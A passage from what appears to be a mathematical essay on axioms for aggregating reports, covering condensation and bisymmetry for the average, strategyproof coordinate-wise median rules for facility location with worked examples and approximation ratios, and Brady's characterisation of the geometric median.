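Schimmack's *Der Satz vom arithmetischen Mittel in axiomatischer Begründung* (1910) gave a new set of postulates for the average. Beetle's *On the Complete Independence of Schimmack's Postulates for the Arithmetic Mean* (1915) examined whether they are completely independent, meaning that any selection of them can hold while the rest fail. In *Algebraic Means* (1917), Fujisawa complained that Schiaparelli, Schimmack and others had put too much emphasis on formalism and too little on the underlying ideas. He cited a saying that Hilbert had taken from an earlier French mathematician, that a theory is perfect only when one can explain it to the first person one meets in the street.

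A condition from 1926 comes closer to passing that test. According to Marichal, in *On an axiomatization of the quasi-arithmetic mean values without the symmetry axiom*, Bemporad introduced it to characterise the average. It says that if each report in a group is replaced by that group's own mean, the overall mean stays the same:

f(x1, ..., xn) = f(y, ..., y, xk+1, ..., xn), where y = f(x1, ..., xk) appears k times

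*The Mean* calls this condensation, while Marichal prefers decomposability. Gray and Vogt (2015) revived the condition in *Axiomatics for the mean using Bemporad's condition* and connected it with the centre of mass. If part of a body shrinks to a point at its own centre of mass, the centre of mass of the whole body does not move.

The example of the three councils shows why the condition is so powerful. When there are only two reports, anonymity, translation and point reflection already require the result to be their midpoint. For three reports, we write k for the unknown result f(0, 0, 1).

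1. Replace 0 and 1 by their midpoint. Then f(0, 1, 5) = f(0.5, 0.5, 5) = 0.5 + 4.5k, by translation and scaling.
2. Alternatively, replace 1 and 5 by theirs. Then f(0, 1, 5) = f(0, 3, 3) = 3 − 3k, where point reflection supplies the minus sign.
3. The two must agree, so 7.5k = 2.5 and k = 1/3. The result is 2, the average.

*The Mean* proves the general case by adding one report at a time, and shows that requiring the condition for groups of two is enough.

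The median violates condensation. If A and C, at 0 and 5, are each replaced by their midpoint, the list 0, 1, 5 becomes 2.5, 1, 2.5, and the median rises from 1 to 2.5. Marichal notes that de Finetti observed this failure in 1931. One could therefore object that condensation, too, was chosen to exclude the median.

It does have a practical use that smoothness lacks. Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* treats ease of algebraic handling as by far the most important requirement for an average. In particular, the average of a combined series should follow readily from the averages of its parts, and so should the average of a sum. Suppose two districts report only their medians, 2 and 4. If their figures are 1, 2, 9 and 3, 4, 5, the median for the whole province is 3.5. If they are 1, 2, 2 and 4, 4, 5, it is 3. The province can calculate its average, however, from each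 district's average and number of reports. This is a good reason for a statistical office to publish averages, though it has little bearing on where a clinic should go.

The derivation above uses point reflection. Marichal and colleagues drop it and consider anonymous rules that satisfy translation and homothety and never fall when a report rises. Exactly three such rules also satisfy condensation: the minimum, the maximum and the average. The minimum does so because replacing a group by its smallest member leaves the overall minimum unchanged. Either restoring point reflection or requiring that raising any report strictly raise the result leaves only the average.

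Condensation can even make the anonymity axiom unnecessary. Marichal proves that a rule must be anonymous if it is continuous, respects unanimity, rises strictly with every report, and gives the same result when each report in any subgroup is replaced by the subgroup's aggregate. Unequal weights can fail the last condition. Suppose a rule gives two reports weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and three reports weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Replacing the first two of three reports by their own weighted mean leaves the result unchanged, because both sets of weights count the first report twice as much as the second. Replacing the first and third changes the result, because the three-report weights are in a ratio of 4 to 1, while the two-report weights are in a ratio of 2 to 1.

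### Judges and candidates

Condensation compares groups of different sizes, while a related condition, bisymmetry, works with a fixed number of reports. Marichal and Mathonet, in *A Characterization of the Ordered Weighted Averaging Functions*, explain it with several judges who each score several candidates. We can get one overall score by first combining each candidate's scores and then combining the results, or by first combining each judge's scores and then combining those results. Bisymmetry requires both methods to give the same number.

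For two reports, the rule is the minimum plus c times the range, where c is a free number between 0 and 1. A single table is enough to determine c. In this table, two judges both give the first candidate a score of c, and they give the second candidate 0 and 1.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | c | c | c |
| Candidate 2 | 0 | 1 | c |
| Combined | c² | 2c − c² | |

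Combining by candidate first gives c. Combining by judge first gives c² + c(2c − 2c²) = 3c² − 2c³. The two are equal only if

c(2c − 1)(c − 1) = 0

so c is 0, 1/2 or 1, and the rule is the minimum, the average or the maximum. With c = 1/4, by contrast, one route gives 0.25 and the other about 0.156. Marichal and colleagues prove that the same three rules are the only survivors for any number of reports, again among anonymous rules that satisfy translation and homothety and never fall when a report rises. If anonymity goes too, the survivors are the weighted averages and the minimum or maximum of some fixed subgroup.

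The median fails here as well. Let three judges pass (1) or fail (0) three candidates:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Candidate 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 1 | 0 | 0 | |

The median of the candidates' medians is 1, and the median of the judges' medians is 0. The average is 4/9 by either route.

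Marichal and Mathonet call bisymmetry rather natural, but they also study a weaker version, which applies only when all the judges rank the candidates in the same order and the same judges are strict with every candidate. Every weighted sum of order statistics, including the median, satisfies the weaker version. The full condition rules out some of these sums, including the median, only because it also covers tables like the one above, where the judges disagree about who is better. In those cases, it is not obvious that a panel voting on candidates and a panel of panels should reach the same verdict, so it is unclear how much failing bisymmetry should count against the median.

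Both conditions also have a history apart from translation and homothety. Aczél, in *On Mean Values*, describes a theorem that Kolmogorov and Nagumo proved independently in 1930. If a rule is anonymous, continuous and strictly increasing, respects unanimity and satisfies condensation, then it is a quasi-arithmetic mean, which has the form

f(x1, ..., xn) = g⁻¹((g(x1) + ... + g(xn))/n)

for some continuous and strictly increasing function g. In other words, it converts the reports to another scale, averages them there and converts back. Aczél proved in 1948 that bisymmetry can take the place of condensation. The logarithm gives the geometric mean, and the exponential function gives the logarithm of the average exponential, a rule that satisfies translation but not homothety. The geometric mean does the reverse. The average is the only quasi-arithmetic mean that satisfies both, so here the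 two scale axioms do the final selecting: condensation establishes that the rule averages on some scale, and the axioms establish that the scale is the original one.

### Dividing a budget

The most persuasive case for the average comes from a problem where the two scale axioms are not needed at all. Elkind, Greger and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Score*, consider a town that asks each resident how to divide its budget. Each proposal is a list of shares that add up to 1, and so is the result. They prove that with three or more departments, the average is the only rule that satisfies anonymity and two further conditions:

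- **Score-unanimity:** if every resident gives a department the same share, it gets that share.
- **Independence:** a department's share depends only on the shares that the residents propose for that department.

The reason is that the shares have to add up. Suppose the departments are streets, parks and safety. Let u be the list of shares that the residents propose for streets, and v the list for parks. Now suppose every resident moves all their parks money to streets. The proposals for safety have not changed, so by independence its share stays the same. Parks gets nothing, by score-unanimity. Streets must therefore receive exactly what streets and parks received before:

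g(u + v) = g(u) + h(v)

where g and h are the formulas for streets and parks. If u is a list of zeros, this says that g and h are the same formula. The rule is therefore additive, and because no share can be negative, an additive formula must be a weighted sum. Anonymity makes the weights equal.

Schiaparelli had to justify additivity with an argument that pairs measurements, and a critic could reject the pairing. Here additivity follows from the fixed total. Independence is the premise open to question. Elkind and colleagues admit that it is demanding, but point out that without it a department could lose money merely because residents had changed their minds about other departments. The argument fails with only two departments because there is no third share to hold fixed, and in that case the median satisfies all the conditions.

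Elkind and colleagues also prove a version that does not assume independence. It covers rules that combine the proposals for each department separately and then rescale the results to add up to 1. With four or more departments, the average is the only such rule that satisfies anonymity, score-unanimity and continuity. The rescaled median, for example, violates score-unanimity. If three residents propose (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), (0.4, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0, 0.6), the medians are 0.4, 0, 0 and 0, so rescaling gives the first department the whole budget, although all three residents proposed 40%. The average gives it 40% and each of the others 20%.

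Equal influence has a more natural meaning here than it had for telescopes or clinics. Averaging the proposals has the same result as giving each of the n residents 1/n of the money to spend as they like. If six of ten residents want to spend everything on parks and four want to spend everything on streets, the average splits the budget 60 to 40, while the rule that minimises the total coordinate-by-coordinate distance to the proposals gives parks everything. Elkind and colleagues count proportionality of this kind among the average's main advantages.

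The average has drawbacks here too. If three residents propose (0, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the average is (0.167, 0.333, 0.5). Measured by coordinate-by-coordinate distance, the budget (0, 0.5, 0.5) is better than the average for the first resident and no worse for the other two. Residents can also gain by exaggerating, although nobody can ask for more than 100%. Elkind and colleagues think this matters less at a large conference dividing its time among activities, where attendees can hardly guess each other's proposals, than in a family or a small organisation where everyone knows what the others want.

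## What singles out the coordinate-wise median when voters are strategic

Exaggeration is a bigger problem for the average on a road than in a budget, because a reported location has no limit, while a budget share can't exceed 100%. Suppose councils A, B and C want a shared clinic at kilometres 0, 1 and 5. Honest reports give an average of 2, but A can bring it to 0 by reporting −6, and C can bring it to 5 by reporting 14. If both try, they never settle, because A wants the three reports to add up to 0, C wants them to add up to 15, and each can always respond with a more extreme number.

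Under a strategyproof rule, no such false report ever pays. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, write this as

‖f(x1, ..., xi, ..., xn) − xi‖ ≤ ‖f(x1, ..., x′, ..., xn) − xi‖

where xi is the point that voter i really wants and x′ is any false report. The inequality must hold for every voter and every false report, whatever the others report.

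We can check whether a rule is strategyproof by fixing everyone else's reports and looking at the results that one voter can still bring about. Jia calls this set the voter's menu. A rule is strategyproof if an honest report always gets the voter a point on the menu as close as possible to the one they want. Under the average, the menu is the whole line, and an honest report almost never produces the best point on it. Under the median, with A and B at 0 and 1, C's menu is the stretch of road from 0 to 1. C wants 5, and an honest report of 5 produces 1, the nearest point on the menu.

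### Phantom votes

Other rules on a line are strategyproof besides the median. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) found all the anonymous and efficient ones among rules that use only each voter's favourite point. He assumed that voters like other points less the further they lie from their favourite on either side. Each of these rules takes the median of the n voters' reports and n − 1 fixed ballots, which later authors call phantom votes. Some phantom votes may be at plus or minus infinity, where they only shift which real report comes out in the middle.

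With three councils there are two phantoms:

| Positions of the two phantoms | Result for 0, 1, 5 | Result for 10, 11, 15 |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ and +∞ | 1 | 11 |
| −∞ and −∞ | 0 | 10 |
| +∞ and +∞ | 5 | 15 |
| 3 and 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 10 |

The first three rules are the median, the minimum and the maximum. With both phantoms at 3, the clinic stays at kilometre 3 unless all three councils want it on the same side of that point. This is the false-name-proof rule of Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo with α = 3. Putting all n − 1 phantoms at α gives their rule for n voters.

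The rule remains strategyproof with phantoms because a voter can't move them. The phantoms and the other voters' reports form a list of 2n − 2 fixed numbers, and the voter's menu is the interval between the two middle ones. If both phantoms are at 3, the fixed numbers for C are 0, 1, 3 and 3, so C's menu runs from 1 to 3, and if C honestly reports 5, the outcome is 3.

Moulin allows voters to dislike a kilometre to the left more than a kilometre to the right. If every voter cares only about distance, some further rules become strategyproof. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, characterise them as Moulin's rules disturbed by jumps. Suppose the clinic must go into one of two existing buildings, at kilometres 0 and 4, and each report counts as a vote for the nearer building. With an odd number of voters and no reports exactly halfway,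 nobody who wants the nearer building can gain by lying. But a voter at 1.9 who would rather travel right than left might prefer the building at 4, and would have to lie to vote for it.

Rules of this kind never select certain outcomes, which is useful when some sites are unavailable. The translation axiom excludes these rules because shifting all the reports by the same amount must shift the result by that amount, so any point can be the result.

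### What translation and reflection leave on the line

The last two rules in the table fail the translation axiom. When every report rises by 10, their results should rise from 3 to 13 and from 2 to 12, but both rules return 10.

The translation axiom rules out phantoms at finite positions. Let the phantoms be p1 ≤ ... ≤ p(n−1), and suppose k voters report a point far to the left of every finite phantom while the other n − k report a point far to the right. If p(n−k) is finite, it is the median of the full list. When every voter's report moves one kilometre to the right, the reports stay on the same sides of the finite phantoms, so the median is still p(n−k), although the axiom requires it to move one kilometre too. Letting k run from 1 to n − 1 covers every phantom.

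So every phantom must be at plus or minus infinity. If j of them are at minus infinity and the rest are at plus infinity, the rule returns the (n − j)-th smallest report, so it is an order statistic. When the number of voters is odd, the median is the only order statistic that also commutes with point reflection, which makes it the only anonymous, strategyproof rule on the line that commutes with both translation and point reflection.

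With an even number of voters, no rule has all four properties. The usual compromise, taking the midpoint of the two middle reports, is not strategyproof. For example, if there are two voters and one reports 1, a voter whose ideal point is 0 can move the outcome from 1/2 to 0 by reporting −1.

Two voters are the worst case for this rule, because there is no report to the left of the voter at 0 to limit how far that voter can move the midpoint. Suppose four voters want 0, 1, 5 and 7, so that the midpoint is 3. If the voter at 1 reports 0 or anything lower, the midpoint falls only to 2.5, because the honest report at 0 becomes the lower middle value. In general, such a voter gains at most half the gap to the next report. This is a small drawback of treating left and right alike when the electorate is large and reports are closely spaced, but in a committee of two it defeats the purpose of the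 rule.

### The plane

The coordinate-wise median remains strategyproof on a map. In the three-village example, the marks are (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the clinic goes to (1, 1). The third council's menu, the set of points it can obtain by changing its mark, is a rectangle with first coordinate between 0 and 1 and second coordinate between 0 and 2. Moving each coordinate of (2, 1) separately to the nearest value the rectangle allows gives the nearest point in the rectangle, which is (1, 1), the same point that the medians give.

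Honest reporting remains optimal when voters weigh the two directions unequally. If the council minds a kilometre east more than a kilometre north, (1, 1) is still its best point in the rectangle. But an honest report may not select the best point on the menu when a voter's preferred position on one axis depends on the position on the other. For example, a legislator who cares mainly about total spending may accept more for education only if defence gets less.

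Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, studied voters with separable preferences, whose ranking of the options on one issue does not depend on the outcome of another. With such voters, any unanimous strategyproof rule splits into a separate phantom rule for each coordinate. Jia points out that this is easier to prove than a result about plain distance, because two voters with the same ideal point can care differently about east and north, so the axes are already built into the preferences. Plain distance does not single out any axes, so if a rule treats two directions separately, that must come from strategyproofness and the other axioms.

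Kim and Roush (1984), in *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions*, proved that in the plane, when voters care only about straight-line distance, every continuous, anonymous and strategyproof rule is a median with phantoms in each coordinate of some coordinate system. Peters, van der Stel and Storcken (1993), in *Range convexity, continuity, and strategy-proofness of voting schemes*, showed that a strategyproof rule in the plane is continuous exactly when the set of its possible results is convex, meaning that it contains the segment between any two of its points. A strategyproof rule that is also unanimous can return every point of the plane, so it is continuous.

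Goel and Hann-Caruthers collect the results for an odd number of voters. In each row, the rule must also be anonymous and strategyproof:

| Further requirement | Rules that remain, in some set of axes |
|---|---|
| Continuity | Coordinate-wise medians with n + 1 phantoms |
| Unanimity | Coordinate-wise medians with n − 1 phantoms |
| Pareto optimality | The coordinate-wise median without phantoms |

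The two extra phantoms in the first row allow rules that sometimes ignore the voters. For example, with three councils and four phantoms at the crossroads, the clinic always goes to the crossroads. A site is Pareto optimal if no other site is better for somebody and worse for nobody. According to *Strategy-proofness, Pareto optimality and strictly convex norms* (2001), the result in the last row also holds for other measures of distance in which the straight line is the only shortest route between two points.

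Both the odd number of voters and the two dimensions matter. In three dimensions, the coordinate-wise median can give nobody any of the budget, and Kim and Roush found that no efficient rule of their kind exists. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (Yu, 2026) gives a parallel result for groups that choose an interval, such as the start and end of a meeting. Taking the median start and the median end is the only efficient, anonymous and strategyproof rule when the number of people is odd. With an even number, no such rule exists. For example, suppose one person proposes 10:00 to 13:00 and another 11:00 to 12:00. Taking the earlier start and the earlier end gives 10:00 to 12:00, but if both people judge by straight-line distance from their own start and end times, they would prefer 10:30 to 12:30.

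The Pareto route to the coordinate-wise median is therefore closed in higher dimensions. Translation offers another one.

### Any number of dimensions

Jia proves that, for n ≥ 3 voters and any number of dimensions, a rule is anonymous, unanimous, translation-equivariant, strategyproof and of bounded individual influence if and only if it uses a fixed set of perpendicular axes and returns the k-th smallest reported coordinate along each axis, for a fixed k other than 1 or n. k may differ from axis to axis. With five voters, for example, the rule could take the second-smallest eastward coordinate and the median northward coordinate.

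Bounded individual influence means that every menu is bounded, so one voter cannot push the result arbitrarily far once the other reports are fixed. For the rules in the theorem, this is equivalent to f(a, b, ..., b) = b, which means that a single voter cannot overturn the agreement of all the others.

Four of the five premises each exclude a rule that passes all the others:

| Premise | A rule that violates only this one |
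|---|---|
| Anonymity | Coordinate-wise median of four voters with one of them counted twice |
| Translation | Median of five reports and two phantoms at 0 |
| Strategyproofness | Geometric median of an odd number of reports |
| Bounded individual influence | Minimum in each coordinate |

In Jia's example with phantoms, the rule gives 2 for reports 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, but when all the reports drop by 3 it gives 0 instead of −1. Under the minimum, a voter's menu runs from minus infinity up to the lowest of the other reports, so one person can lower the result without limit. Nobody gains by doing so, but the premise guards against mistakes and malice, which strategyproofness does not cover.

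Unanimity is missing from the table because the other premises imply it. Suppose f returns c when everyone reports 0. A voter who wanted c could get it by reporting 0, so an honest report of c must also produce c. Changing the reports from 0 to c one at a time therefore gives f(c, ..., c) = c. But translation gives f(c, ..., c) = c + f(0, ..., 0) = 2c. Hence c = 0, and by translation again, f(x, ..., x) = x for every x.

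With three voters, the middle rank is the only one that is neither lowest nor highest, so the theorem allows only the coordinate-wise median, with the choice of axes left open. With a larger odd number of voters, adding point reflection as an axiom has the same effect, as it does on the line.

The axes must also be the same for every profile, which rules out removing the dependence on axes by averaging over all of them. Grübel's average of the coordinate-wise medians over every orientation of the map satisfies the other premises when the number of reports is odd, so voters must sometimes be able to manipulate it. More generally, no rule that meets Jia's premises can satisfy the rotation axiom in two or more dimensions.

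### Why the menus have to be boxes

It is easy to find a rule without axes that is safe against one voter. One such rule takes the disc whose diameter is the segment between A's and B's marks, and places the clinic at the point in the disc nearest C's mark. C can't gain by lying, because the disc is C's menu and C already gets the nearest point in it. In the running example, the clinic goes to (1.618, 1). If B and C exchange marks, it goes to (1, 1.618), so the rule isn't anonymous.

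With rectangles, the nearest point is the same whichever of the three points is compared with the rectangle spanned by the other two. The point (1, 1) is the nearest to (2, 1) in the rectangle spanned by (0, 0) and (1, 2), to (1, 2) in the rectangle spanned by (0, 0) and (2, 1), and to (0, 0) in the rectangle spanned by (1, 2) and (2, 1). Jia's proof shows that, under the premises, only boxes with a common set of axes can produce this agreement.

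For larger groups, the proof removes two voters at a time. When the other reports are fixed, there is exactly one point that either of the two voters can report to stop the other from moving the result. For the median of five numbers with three fixed at 0, 1 and 5, that point is 1, because the median of 0, 1, 1, 5 and any fifth number is 1. These points define a rule for the remaining n − 2 voters, which in this example is the median of three. Jia shows that the menus of the smaller rule are boxes, that all the boxes share one set of axes, and that a rule using rank k in the smaller group must come from a rule using rank k + 1 in the larger one, as the median of three (rank 2) comes from the median of five (rank 3).

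The other technical step extends Peters, van der Stel and Storcken's continuity result from the plane to every finite dimension. Unanimity then guarantees continuity everywhere, so Jia does not have to assume that small changes in the reports have small effects.

### Homothety for free

Jia does not assume the homothety axiom. For strategyproof rules it follows from translation, and the proof is short. Let y be the result for the reports x1, ..., xn, and let t be any positive factor.

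1. Fix all the reports except x1. Voter 1's menu is convex, and y is its nearest point to x1. If voter 1's report moves along the ray from y through x1, in either direction but not past y, then y is still the nearest point. So the report y + t(x1 − y) also gives y.
2. Do the same for every other voter in turn. The result is still y after each change, so f(y + t(x1 − y), ..., y + t(xn − y)) = y.
3. Each of these reports equals txi + (1 − t)y. By translation, the common term (1 − t)y comes out, which gives f(tx1, ..., txn) + (1 − t)y = y.
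4. Hence f(tx1, ..., txn) = ty, which is the homothety axiom about the origin.

For example, the median of 0, 1 and 5 is 1. Doubling each report's distance from 1 gives −1, 1 and 9, whose median is still 1. Adding 1 to each of these gives 0, 2 and 10, which are double the original reports and have a median of 2.

Steps 1 and 2 do not use translation. Every continuous strategyproof rule, even one with phantoms, respects a homothety centred on its own result. Translation extends this property to other centres. Scaling about zero cannot replace translation, because the median with two phantoms at 0 scales correctly about zero but does not always shift with the reports.

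If a town accepts anonymity and translation and wants a rule that gives its councils no reason to lie, that rule will also be independent of the unit, so the town doesn't need to assume homothety separately.

### What honest reporting costs

Unlike the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median does not minimise the total straight-line distance to the reports. The loss can be measured by dividing the total distance at the chosen site by the smallest possible total. The rule's approximation ratio is the largest value of this quotient over all profiles. For the three villages, the totals are 3.414 and 3.346 km, so the quotient is 1.02 and the total distance is 2% above the minimum.

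Three villages on a map can do worse, but not much. Goel and Hann-Caruthers show that the worst case has marks at (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), up to shifts and changes of scale. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), with a total distance of 5. The geometric median is (0, 1), with a total of 2√5, or about 4.472. The quotient is √5/2, or about 1.118. For any odd number n of voters in the plane, they find a ratio of

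√2 × √(n² + 1)/(n + 1)

which is about 1.202 for five voters and approaches √2, or about 1.414, as n grows. For even n it is exactly √2 when ties go to the lower value. If half the voters mark (1, 0) and half mark (0, 1), that tie-break sends the clinic to (0, 0), a distance of 1 from everyone, whereas any site on the segment between the marks has an average distance of 0.707.

In d dimensions, the standard bound used to be √d. It comes from comparing two ways of measuring distance. The coordinate-wise median minimises the total coordinate-by-coordinate distance, and this kind of distance is never less than the straight-line distance and never more than √d times it. For a vector with a million coordinates, the bound is 1,000, which is no assurance at all. Gravin and Jia (2025), in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in ℝᵈ*, report that most researchers believed the true ratio grew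 in the same way. They prove that it never exceeds

√(6√3 − 8) ≈ 1.547

in any dimension and for any number of voters, and they give examples that approach this value as the dimension grows.

An example with 101 voters and 100 coordinates comes fairly close. Let 42 voters report 1 in every coordinate. Each of the other 59 reports 3.2 in 13 coordinates and 0 in the rest, arranged so that at most eight of them report 3.2 in any one coordinate. At most 50 voters then report a positive number in each coordinate, so the coordinate-wise median is the origin, even though the origin is at a distance of at least 10 from every report. The total distance to the reports is about 1,101 from the origin and 722 from the point with 1 in every coordinate. The median's total distance is therefore at least 1.52 times the minimum, while the old bound would have allowed a factor of 10.

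### No anonymous rule does better

Could another strategyproof rule have a lower ratio? Goel and Hann-Caruthers proved that no anonymous one does in the plane, for an odd number of voters. Jia extends this to every number of voters from three upwards and every number of dimensions. The result doesn't assume the translation axiom. Instead, the proof shows that a rule without it cannot gain anything from that freedom:

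1. Suppose some anonymous strategyproof rule had a lower ratio than the coordinate-wise median. Move all the reports very far in one direction, apply the rule, and move the result back. For a suitable direction, the results settle down to those of a new rule that satisfies the translation axiom and has no higher ratio.
2. The coordinate-wise median's ratio is below 2, so the new rule's is too. A ratio below n − 1 implies bounded influence. (The minimum has a ratio of at least n − 1: for one report of 0 and n − 1 reports of 1, it costs n − 1 where 1 would do.)
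3. By the theorem above, the new rule must return a fixed order statistic along each axis.
4. Flipping an axis turns rank k into rank n + 1 − k and leaves the ratio unchanged. The median lies in the box whose corners are the results under all possible flips. Total distance is a convex function of the site, so inside a box it never exceeds its largest value at the corners. The median's ratio is therefore no higher than that of the new rule, which contradicts the assumption.

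On the line, Jia's rule with five voters and two phantoms at 0 illustrates the first step. When the reports move far to the right, both phantoms lie to their left, and the rule selects the second-lowest report. The original rule and the second-lowest report both have a ratio of 3/2. By symmetry, so does the second-highest report. The median, which lies between the second-lowest and second-highest reports, has a ratio of 1.

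The ratio is the same for every choice of axes, so it doesn't help in choosing them. The result also measures every rule by total distance, which the geometric median minimises by definition. Someone who prefers the average would use squared distances instead. Goel and Hann-Caruthers find that the coordinate-wise median is also the best strategyproof rule in the plane by that measure. The square root of its sum of squared distances is at most √2 times the minimum, and no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a lower ratio. Jia leaves other aims open, such as keeping the furthest voter's distance small in higher dimensions, and notes that ranks other than the middle one may suit them better.

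### The price of anonymity

Without anonymity, a small group can sometimes do better. In Jia's example, four voters in three dimensions report (1, 1, 1), (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), so the values in each coordinate are 0, 0, 1 and 2. If ties go to the lower value, the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), and its total distance from the voters is 6 + √3, or 7.732. The total from (1, 1, 1) is 3√3, or 5.196, so the ratio is at least 1.488. Flipping the axes gives the same figure for every other fixed way of choosing between the two middle values.

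If one designated voter is counted twice, the four voters cast five votes and no coordinate can tie. The extra vote works much like a committee chair's casting vote. If the designated voter is the one at (1, 1, 1), the rule selects the ideal site. If it is the one at (2, 0, 0), the rule selects (1, 0, 0), with a total distance of 6.886 and a quotient of 1.325. Jia proves that the quotient never exceeds √2, or about 1.414, for any four reports in any number of dimensions. The rule is still strategyproof because every menu is still a box.

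Requiring anonymity thus raises the worst case from 1.414 to at least 1.488. The increase is modest, and much of it comes from the difficulty of handling an even number of voters. A town that objects to giving one council a second vote would have good reason to accept it.

The loss from requiring anonymity also disappears as the population grows. Jia proves that in any fixed number of dimensions, the best ratio among all deterministic strategyproof rules, anonymous or not, approaches the highest ratio that the coordinate-wise median has for any number of voters. The proof turns a rule for a huge population into one for a small group by filling each position in the population with the report of a randomly chosen group member. The rule may give some positions more weight than others, but every member has the same chance of filling each one, so on average the rule treats them alike. Jia shows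 that only a limited number of positions can have much influence. Once the procedure fixes the reports in those positions, the remaining random choices hardly affect the result. In the limit, this gives an anonymous strategyproof rule for the small group with the same guarantee, and such a rule can't beat the coordinate-wise median. Therefore, no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below 1.547 across all populations and dimensions. In higher dimensions, the exact optimum for a given number of voters without anonymity is still unknown.

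### Voters who act together

Strategyproofness means that no voter can gain by lying alone, but on a line, the median also prevents groups from gaining by lying together. Anyone who would gain if the median moved right already reports a point to its right, and changing those reports can't move the median further right.

This protection fails on a map. In the three-village example, the councils at (1, 2) and (2, 1) are each 1 km from the clinic at (1, 1). If both report (1.5, 1.5), two of the three reports coincide, so the clinic goes there and is only 0.707 km from each of them. The council at (0, 0) is then 2.121 km from the clinic instead of 1.414 km.

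Tang, Yu and Zhao (2020), in *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space*, call a rule group-strategyproof if no group can misreport so that all its members end up strictly closer to the result. They prove that in two or more dimensions, every deterministic, unanimous and group-strategyproof rule is a dictatorship. With n voters, a dictatorship can make the total distance n − 1 times the minimum, as when the dictator lives far from a village where all the others live. For 101 voters that is a factor of 100, compared with less than 1.55 for the coordinate-wise median. Protection against single liars is therefore the better choice unless voters can easily form pacts and trust each other to keep them.

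## What singles out the geometric median, and how far it can be manipulated

Under Jia's premises, a rule under which no voter can ever gain by lying must have fixed axes, so its outcome cannot always rotate with the map. The geometric median rotates with the map under every rotation, so a voter must sometimes be able to gain by lying. It does satisfy a weaker condition, Maskin monotonicity, and with three voters it is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with anonymity and neutrality.

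### Maskin monotonicity

Maskin monotonicity requires a chosen point to stay chosen when preferences change, as long as it does not fall relative to any other point in anyone's preferences. Brady's *Topics in Voting and Choice Theory* (2016) uses it, in a chapter written with Christopher Chambers, as the spatial counterpart of May's positive responsiveness.

Suppose every voter prefers nearer points, the clinic is at y, and one voter's ideal point is x. The points that this voter likes at least as much as y form a disc around x whose edge passes through y. If the ideal point changes to x′, then y has not fallen relative to any other point exactly when the new disc lies inside the old one. Both edges pass through y, so this happens only when x′ lies on the segment from x to y. Maskin monotonicity therefore requires the choice to stay the same when the voters' ideal points move straight towards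 the chosen point, by any amounts and without passing it.

The geometric median stays where it is when a voter moves their report straight toward it, because the move changes the report's distance from the median but not its direction, so the unit vectors from the median to the reports still sum to zero. If the report reaches the median, the unit vectors toward the other reports sum to a vector of length one, which a single report at that point is enough to balance. Brady credits the result to Gini and Galvani, who published it in 1929.

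The average does not obey it. In Brady's example, n voters report e, −e, 0, ..., 0, where e is a vector of length one, and the average is 0. If the first voter moves halfway towards this average, the reports become e/2, −e, 0, ..., 0 and the average moves away from that voter, to −e/(2n).

Every strategyproof rule satisfies Maskin monotonicity, because the nearest point on a voter's menu stays the nearest when the voter's ideal point moves straight towards it. The converse fails, since the geometric median satisfies Maskin monotonicity but is not strategyproof.

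The condition also limits what a group can achieve with more elaborate procedures than asking voters for their ideal points. *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjöström, 2002) describes the implementation problem as designing a game whose equilibrium outcomes meet the standard set by a given rule. In a Nash equilibrium, no voter can gain by changing only their own move. Suppose y is an equilibrium outcome, and preferences then change without y falling relative to any other point in anyone's ranking. Nobody has gained a reason to change their move, so y is still an equilibrium outcome. Any rule that a game implements in this sense must therefore satisfy Maskin monotonicity.

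Maskin showed that, with three or more voters, the condition is also sufficient if the rule chooses a point whenever all voters but one like it best, as the geometric median does. So there is a game whose only equilibrium outcome is the geometric median of the voters' true ideal points, even though voters may lie if simply asked for those points. However, Nash equilibrium normally assumes that the voters know one another's preferences, which is more plausible for three village councils than for a large electorate.

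### Why three voters leave only one rule

Brady's theorem covers three voters in a space of any dimension. The geometric median is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and Maskin monotonicity. The main steps of the proof are short:

1. The result lies in the convex hull of the reports. If it did not, a line (or a flat wall, in higher dimensions) would separate it from them. Move every report straight towards the result until it reaches the line. By Maskin monotonicity, the result stays where it is. Now reflect everything in the line. The reports do not move, but the result does, which contradicts neutrality.
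2. If the reports form an equilateral triangle, the result is its centre. Reflecting the triangle in one of its axes only swaps two reports. By anonymity the result stays put, and by neutrality it follows the reflection, so it must lie on that axis. The same is true of the other two axes.
3. If no angle of the triangle exceeds 120 degrees, the ropes at the geometric median meet at 120 degrees. Lengthen the shorter ropes until all three are equally long. Their ends now form an equilateral triangle, and by step 2 the rule chooses its centre, which is the geometric median. Moving the ends back to the original marks is a move straight towards the chosen point, so the choice stays the same.

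For the three villages, the ropes are 1.713, 0.816 and 0.816 km long. Lengthening the two short ropes to match the longest moves their marks to (0.768, 2.866) and (2.866, 0.768). Together with (0, 0), these marks form an equilateral triangle centred on (1.211, 1.211). Brady uses similar moves for triangles with a wider angle, where the geometric median is the corner at that angle, and for three marks on a line.

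All three premises are needed, since for each one there is a rule that violates only that premise. A dictatorship violates only anonymity, and the average violates only Maskin monotonicity. The coordinate-wise median violates only neutrality, because rotating the voters' points does not always rotate the outcome with them. It satisfies Maskin monotonicity because moving a voter's point straight towards the outcome never carries a coordinate past its median, so the outcome stays the same.

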